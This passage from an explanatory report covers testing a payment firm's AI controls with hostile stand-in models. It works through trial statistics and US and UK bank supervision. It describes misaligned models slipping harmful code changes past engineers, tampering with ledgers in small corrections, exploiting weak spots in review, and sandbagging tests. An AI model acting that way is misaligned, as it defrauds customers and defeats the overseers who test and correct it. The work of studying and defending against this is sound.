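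The other two options have the same limitation. A separate system helps little if it has been copying the false records every night, and a rebuild from bare metal gives a firm clean machines but no way to know which data to load onto them. All three options would work much better if each firm also kept regular copies of its customers' balances, checked against outside records and stored where its AI models could not change them. If a rival had to take over Millrace's morning payout, it could then start from the last verified balances and use the banks' files to work out what each shop was owed.

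## What tests with stand-in models can show, and who can run them

Rebuilding records after months of tampering is slow and expensive, so a firm would rather learn beforehand whether its controls would prevent it. AI control researchers propose testing the controls with a stand-in model. The skeptic objects that a stand-in may not behave like a truly hostile model, which raises the question of what such a test can show.

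### What a passed test supports

Suppose Millrace tests its controls on code maintenance. A stand-in tries 300 times to get a harmful software change past the automated tests and the engineers, and fails every time. Millrace can't conclude that its own model is safe. It can conclude that harmful changes should get through at less than a certain rate, on three conditions:

1. The stand-in is at least as able as the deployed model to defeat these controls.
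2. The setting of the test matches real use.
3. Nothing important has changed since the test.

This conclusion depends on conditions that can each fail, but it does not depend on how likely the real model is to be hostile. Testers also avoid much of the problem of models behaving well when they suspect a test, because they instruct the stand-in to misbehave.

The condition on ability concerns these particular controls, so the stand-in's knowledge of them matters as much as its general skill. In the earlier example of a control with one weak spot, an adversary that picked the weak spot half the time was caught about 60% of the time, while one that picks it nine times in ten is caught about 28% of the time. If the stand-in resembles the first adversary and the real model resembles the second, the detection rate in the test will be about twice the real one. Testers can guard against this by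 giving the stand-in more information than the real model is likely to have, such as the written procedures and the reviewers' past decisions.

A stand-in might also underperform on purpose. If testers use a copy of the deployed model and that model is misaligned, it has a reason to do this, because a successful attack would lead the firm to strengthen its controls. A model from another developer is less likely to have the same reason, but it may also be less capable.

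The setting can differ from real use in ways that are easy to overlook. Engineers who know a test is under way read more carefully. They also stay alert if every third change is harmful, but in ordinary work they might not see a harmful one for years. An afternoon's test would miss harm that builds up slowly, like the £40 corrections in Millrace's ledger.

The condition that nothing has changed is probably the hardest to meet. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counted more than 20 new frontier models since work on the review began in late 2025. No single firm uses them all, but the model a firm does use can also change, and so can that model's permissions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes new guidance for examiners at the Office of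 the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. According to the guidance, validating a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications can change its behaviour. Steptoe adds that giving an agent more authority can alter the risk even when the model stays the same.

Suppose Millrace's developer releases a new version every eight weeks and a full retest takes two weeks. Millrace then runs either an untested version or an outdated one a quarter of the time.

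### Three hundred clean trials

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past the controls. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials the bound is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The same arithmetic applied earlier to a model's rate of misbehaviour, but here p measures the controls. The bound does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what Millrace had reason to believe about its controls before the test.

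| Attempts that got through | 95% upper bound after 30 trials | After 300 trials | After 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| One | 15% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Three | 24% | 2.6% | 0.26% |

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and in practice they may not be. A stand-in might make 300 attempts by trying 15 variations on each of 20 ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, Millrace has in effect run 20 trials, and the bound is about 14%.

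A rare weakness causes a different problem. Suppose one kind of change always gets through, and the stand-in tries it once in every 200 attempts on average. The chance that it never comes up in 300 attempts is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. In that case Millrace would report a bound of 1%, which would be correct because the stand-in's true success rate is 0.5%. But the bound applies only to the stand-in's own mixture of attacks, and a model that knew about the weakness would succeed every time.

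Testers can deal with this by letting the stand-in learn from its failures and concentrate on whatever looks most promising. Its attempts are then no longer independent, so testers have to count a whole campaign of attempts as one trial. Ten campaigns without a success give a bound of about 26%, which looks much worse than 1% even though the tests were more thorough.

A good result from the control researchers' own method can still win the argument for the skeptic. The £50,000 safeguard pays for itself only if the chance of a £5 million loss is above 1% a year. Suppose the loss would come from a harmful software change, and the model gets one attempt a year. If 300 clean trials put the chance of success per attempt at no more than 1%, the safeguard is not worth buying, even if Millrace is certain that its model is hostile.

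With 20 attempts a year, however, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. The number of attempts depends on whether the engineers recognise a rejected change as an attack. If they do, they can disable the model at once. If they take it for a mistake and send it back for correction, the model can try again. A test should therefore record whether the engineers recognised the attacks they stopped.

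### Why a failed test is more informative

A single success by the stand-in proves that there is a way past the controls, even if the stand-in is much weaker than the deployed model, because a more able model could presumably do the same. But if a weak stand-in never gets past the controls, that doesn't prove they would stop the deployed model, since the stand-in might have missed a way through.

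Invented figures can show the size of the difference. Suppose Millrace thinks there is a 50% chance that its controls have a serious gap. The test finds 60% of such gaps and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. A pass then raises the chance that the controls are sound from 50% to 70%, and a failure raises the chance of a gap to 92%. If the test found 95% of gaps, a pass would raise the chance that the controls are sound to 95%.

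A firm therefore needs to know what share of weaknesses its test finds before it can interpret a pass. It can estimate this by planting some. If testers secretly plant 20 and the stand-in finds 12, that suggests the test finds about 60% of such weaknesses, though it may find a smaller share of the kinds nobody thought of.

Failed tests can also mislead. The testers may have given the stand-in a password that the real model could never obtain, in which case the gap doesn't exist in practice. Millrace should reproduce a failure under realistic conditions before it spends much money on a repair. It also needs new attacks for the next test, because controls that engineers have adjusted to stop 300 known attempts may not stop any others.

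In 2026, outside testers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage.

### Penetration tests and bank stress tests

Financial firms already rely on two kinds of test that partly resemble this one. One is the bank stress test, which also supports only a conditional claim. A bank that passes should have enough capital if the recession in the scenario happens and the calculations are right. A risk manager who accepts stress tests on those terms has little reason to reject a test with a stand-in model just because no one can put a probability on the real model being hostile.

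Stress tests are only as good as the calculations behind them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis banks relied on risk models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in extreme conditions. The models assigned high confidence to wrong results, and too few people challenged them independently. A test with a stand-in model has the advantage of running the real controls instead of calculating how they should perform. It still needs independent testers, since a firm that wants to pass can choose a weak model as the adversary.

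Unlike a recession, an adversary can also study a bank's defences. Breeden describes a kind of exercise that comes closer to simulating this, in which financial firms respond over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with similar simulations of AI agents. They want to know which features of an agent's design could make many agents trade in the same direction at once. Trading in the same direction is not subversion, but a test of controls could use the same repeated rounds.

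Threat-led penetration tests have a real adversary and use live systems, so they meet the condition on setting better than most tests with stand-ins will. Human testers can also talk a helpdesk into resetting a password, which the model a firm is worried about may or may not be able to do.

Penetration tests provide weaker statistics, because the Bank of England's results include no success rate and even a closely supervised firm may have only one such test every few years. A stand-in model can make hundreds of attempts in a week, and testers can count every one. Repeated trials are therefore better for estimating how often a known control fails, though penetration tests are better for finding gaps that nobody had imagined.

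### Developer and integrator compared

Developers and research groups that work with them have published most of the work on hostile models. An integrator such as Millrace is in a very different position.

| | Developer | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Can retrain it, remove its refusals and read its internal state | Can send it requests and watch what it does |
| Skill | Employs people who test models full time | May have security testers, but seldom specialists in AI |
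| Cost | Can spread one test over all its customers | Pays for tests of its own controls |
| Knowledge of the setting | Knows little about a customer's limits, reviewers or older software | Knows them well and can test them directly |
| Reason to look hard | Wants to sell the model, but a scandal would hurt sales | Bears the loss, but may already depend on the model |

The developer's advantages are greatest for questions about the model. Suppose it costs £300,000 to find out how well a model can hide harmful code. A developer with 1,000 customers could do this once for £300 per customer, and it would make no sense for every customer to repeat the work. But Millrace could not learn from the result whether its own two engineers would notice such code late on a Friday.

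Millrace may struggle to obtain a stand-in. A commercial model's guardrails may make it refuse to play an attacker, just as guardrails blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse a real attack. An open-weight model is easier to adapt, but Breeden puts such models four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. An open-weight stand-in would therefore probably be less able than the newest model on the market, and so fail the condition on ability, but it may have caught up with a version that is eight months old. This gives Millrace a modest reason not to be the first to adopt each new model.

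An integrator also faces a trade-off between realism and the number of trials. Millrace could keep its engineers unaware of the test by planting one harmful change a week among the genuine ones and removing it before anyone installs it. After a year without a miss, it would have 52 trials and an upper bound on the miss rate of about 5.6%. To reach 300 trials quickly, it would have to give the engineers a large batch to review, and they would guess that they were being tested.

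Millrace can afford to run the batch once. Changes that affect payouts need two engineers, so at half an hour per engineer, 300 changes would take 300 hours and cost £24,000 at £80 an hour. Repeating it every eight weeks for each new version would cost about £156,000 a year, more than three times as much as the £50,000 safeguard. A smaller retest of 60 changes would cost £4,800 each time and give a bound of about 5%. Millrace could also skip some versions. The skeptic's complaint about cost is strongest for these repeated tests, because the firm has to pay again whenever a new version makes the old results out of date.

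A human tester with the model's account could check the fraud-review limits in an afternoon. Software either enforces those limits or it doesn't, so 300 trials would add little. Stand-in models are more useful where the control depends on somebody's judgement.

### What US regulators expect

For most of 2026, US guidance on model risk at banks left out generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models. It is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

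A skeptic might welcome the omission. According to American Banker, the American Bankers Association saw the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation, and the opinion piece agrees that the old rules, written for statistical models with predictable outputs, were a poor fit for language models. But it also warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents and who challenges the results, so banks will need answers, though they are free to work out their own.

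The agencies promised a joint request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its technology examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC used it to ask how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. That would matter to a bank that wanted to run a test with a hostile stand-in model, because an examiner could easily mistake the test for recklessness.

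The OCC, acting alone, moved faster. On 4 November it issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after the federal government's new term. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC recognises that conventional validation may fall short when a system gives varying outputs, changes often or depends on another company's model. It also recognises that an agent may cause harm while running normally in a technical sense, and it encourages tests that include adversarial inputs. It wants human reviewers to have the expertise, information and authority to stop an agent, so that their approval is more than a formality.

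This is close to what control researchers want, but adversarial inputs come from someone outside the model, such as a fraudster who hides instructions in a document. The OCC's point about agents that do harm while running normally does cover a misaligned model. Still, a bank could satisfy an examiner on both points without testing its controls against a model that is trying to defeat them.

The framework also gives the skeptic some support. Examiners are to judge a system mainly by the consequences of its actions and the freedom it has, and less by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is the right way to decide which uses to test first, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a test is good enough, because the model's ability then matters a great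 deal.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds, as Millrace's model does. Higher-risk uses may call for tighter limits and more rigorous testing, but the OCC does not assign fixed controls to each level of risk. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

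Supervisors had already been asking banks similar questions in private. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking about suppliers, kill switches and plans for failures. By October the questions focused more on agents, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The three federal agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve what agents do, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and how staff would shut it down. The sources said regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

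A bank could answer most of those questions by describing controls it has on paper. But it has to run a test to learn whether a shutdown works while an agent is in the middle of 500 transactions. Euro area supervisors seem to have this in mind. One source said that they were asking banks to make sure AI systems can be switched off and restarted in a controlled way, and that some firms still had significant gaps.

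### What British regulators expect

British officials have been more open about the limits of their rules, though they do not entirely agree. In the June speech, Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it was unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. She thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. A month later, Mills found the overall framework sound. The firms that took part in the review wanted to know how to apply the existing rules, and none argued for changing the system that holds senior managers personally accountable. But Mills also found that testing and accountability become harder when models change quickly and decisions depend on complex supply chains.

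The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a rule that makes a named manager responsible for an AI system can be sound even if the manager has no good way to tell whether the system is under control.

The FCA published its review of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The review contains 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA reminds firms that they are responsible for the AI systems they buy as well as those they build. It found that firms using AI safely tend to manage their suppliers actively, so that they can anticipate and plan for model updates. A firm needs to know about these updates to tell when an old test result no longer applies.

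Some firms were much less careful. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, and that others had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them. It would make little sense for such a firm to start with tests that use a hostile stand-in model, and the skeptic is right that the firm should spend first on ordinary controls.

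According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA also expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and keep fallbacks, and said that agents require "continuous, conditional assurance". Evidence from stand-in models holds only under certain conditions and only until something changes, so both adjectives suit it. The FCA had not yet explained in detail what this assurance would require, and none of its published expectations requires firms to test against a hostile model.

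These expectations already affect many firms. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full the survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA on 26 October had deployed AI agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, so human approval was still a realistic control. It will become less realistic if firms let agents act on their own.

### Dividing the work

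Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic hold the integrator responsible, but the developer has most of the means to test the model. Neither can supply all the evidence alone. The developer can show how able a stand-in is compared with the model on sale, which Millrace needs to know to check the condition on ability. As the integrator, Millrace can show how its own controls perform against that stand-in, and nobody can check the condition on setting without that evidence.

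Contracts are the obvious way to connect the two. The OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether they have enough rights to monitor, test and restrict a supplier's system, and whether the supplier must warn them of material changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests adding terms on audit rights and help with investigations, because ordinary checks on suppliers may miss AI features that a supplier adds later. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a company of Millrace's size may have to accept the developer's standard ones.

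A developer could also run a hostile version of its model as a service, so that customers could test copies of their controls without holding a dangerous model themselves. Small firms could then test against an adversary as capable as the one they are worried about. Because the developer would be supplying the test of its own product, an outside specialist would have to check that the stand-in was really trying to defeat the controls.

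The FCA already brings outside specialists into testing through AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out their own uses of AI with help from the regulator and Advai, a London company. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, whose projects include payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering. The scheme concentrates on risk management and live monitoring rather than on hostile models, but it combines the technical skill and knowledge of the setting that tests with hostile models need. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

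Firms could share results too. The FCA says its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Millrace could not add another firm's clean trials to its own, because they would have tested different controls. But if a model had slipped a harmful change past the engineers at another payment company, Millrace could plant the same kind of change the following week and see whether its own engineers caught it.
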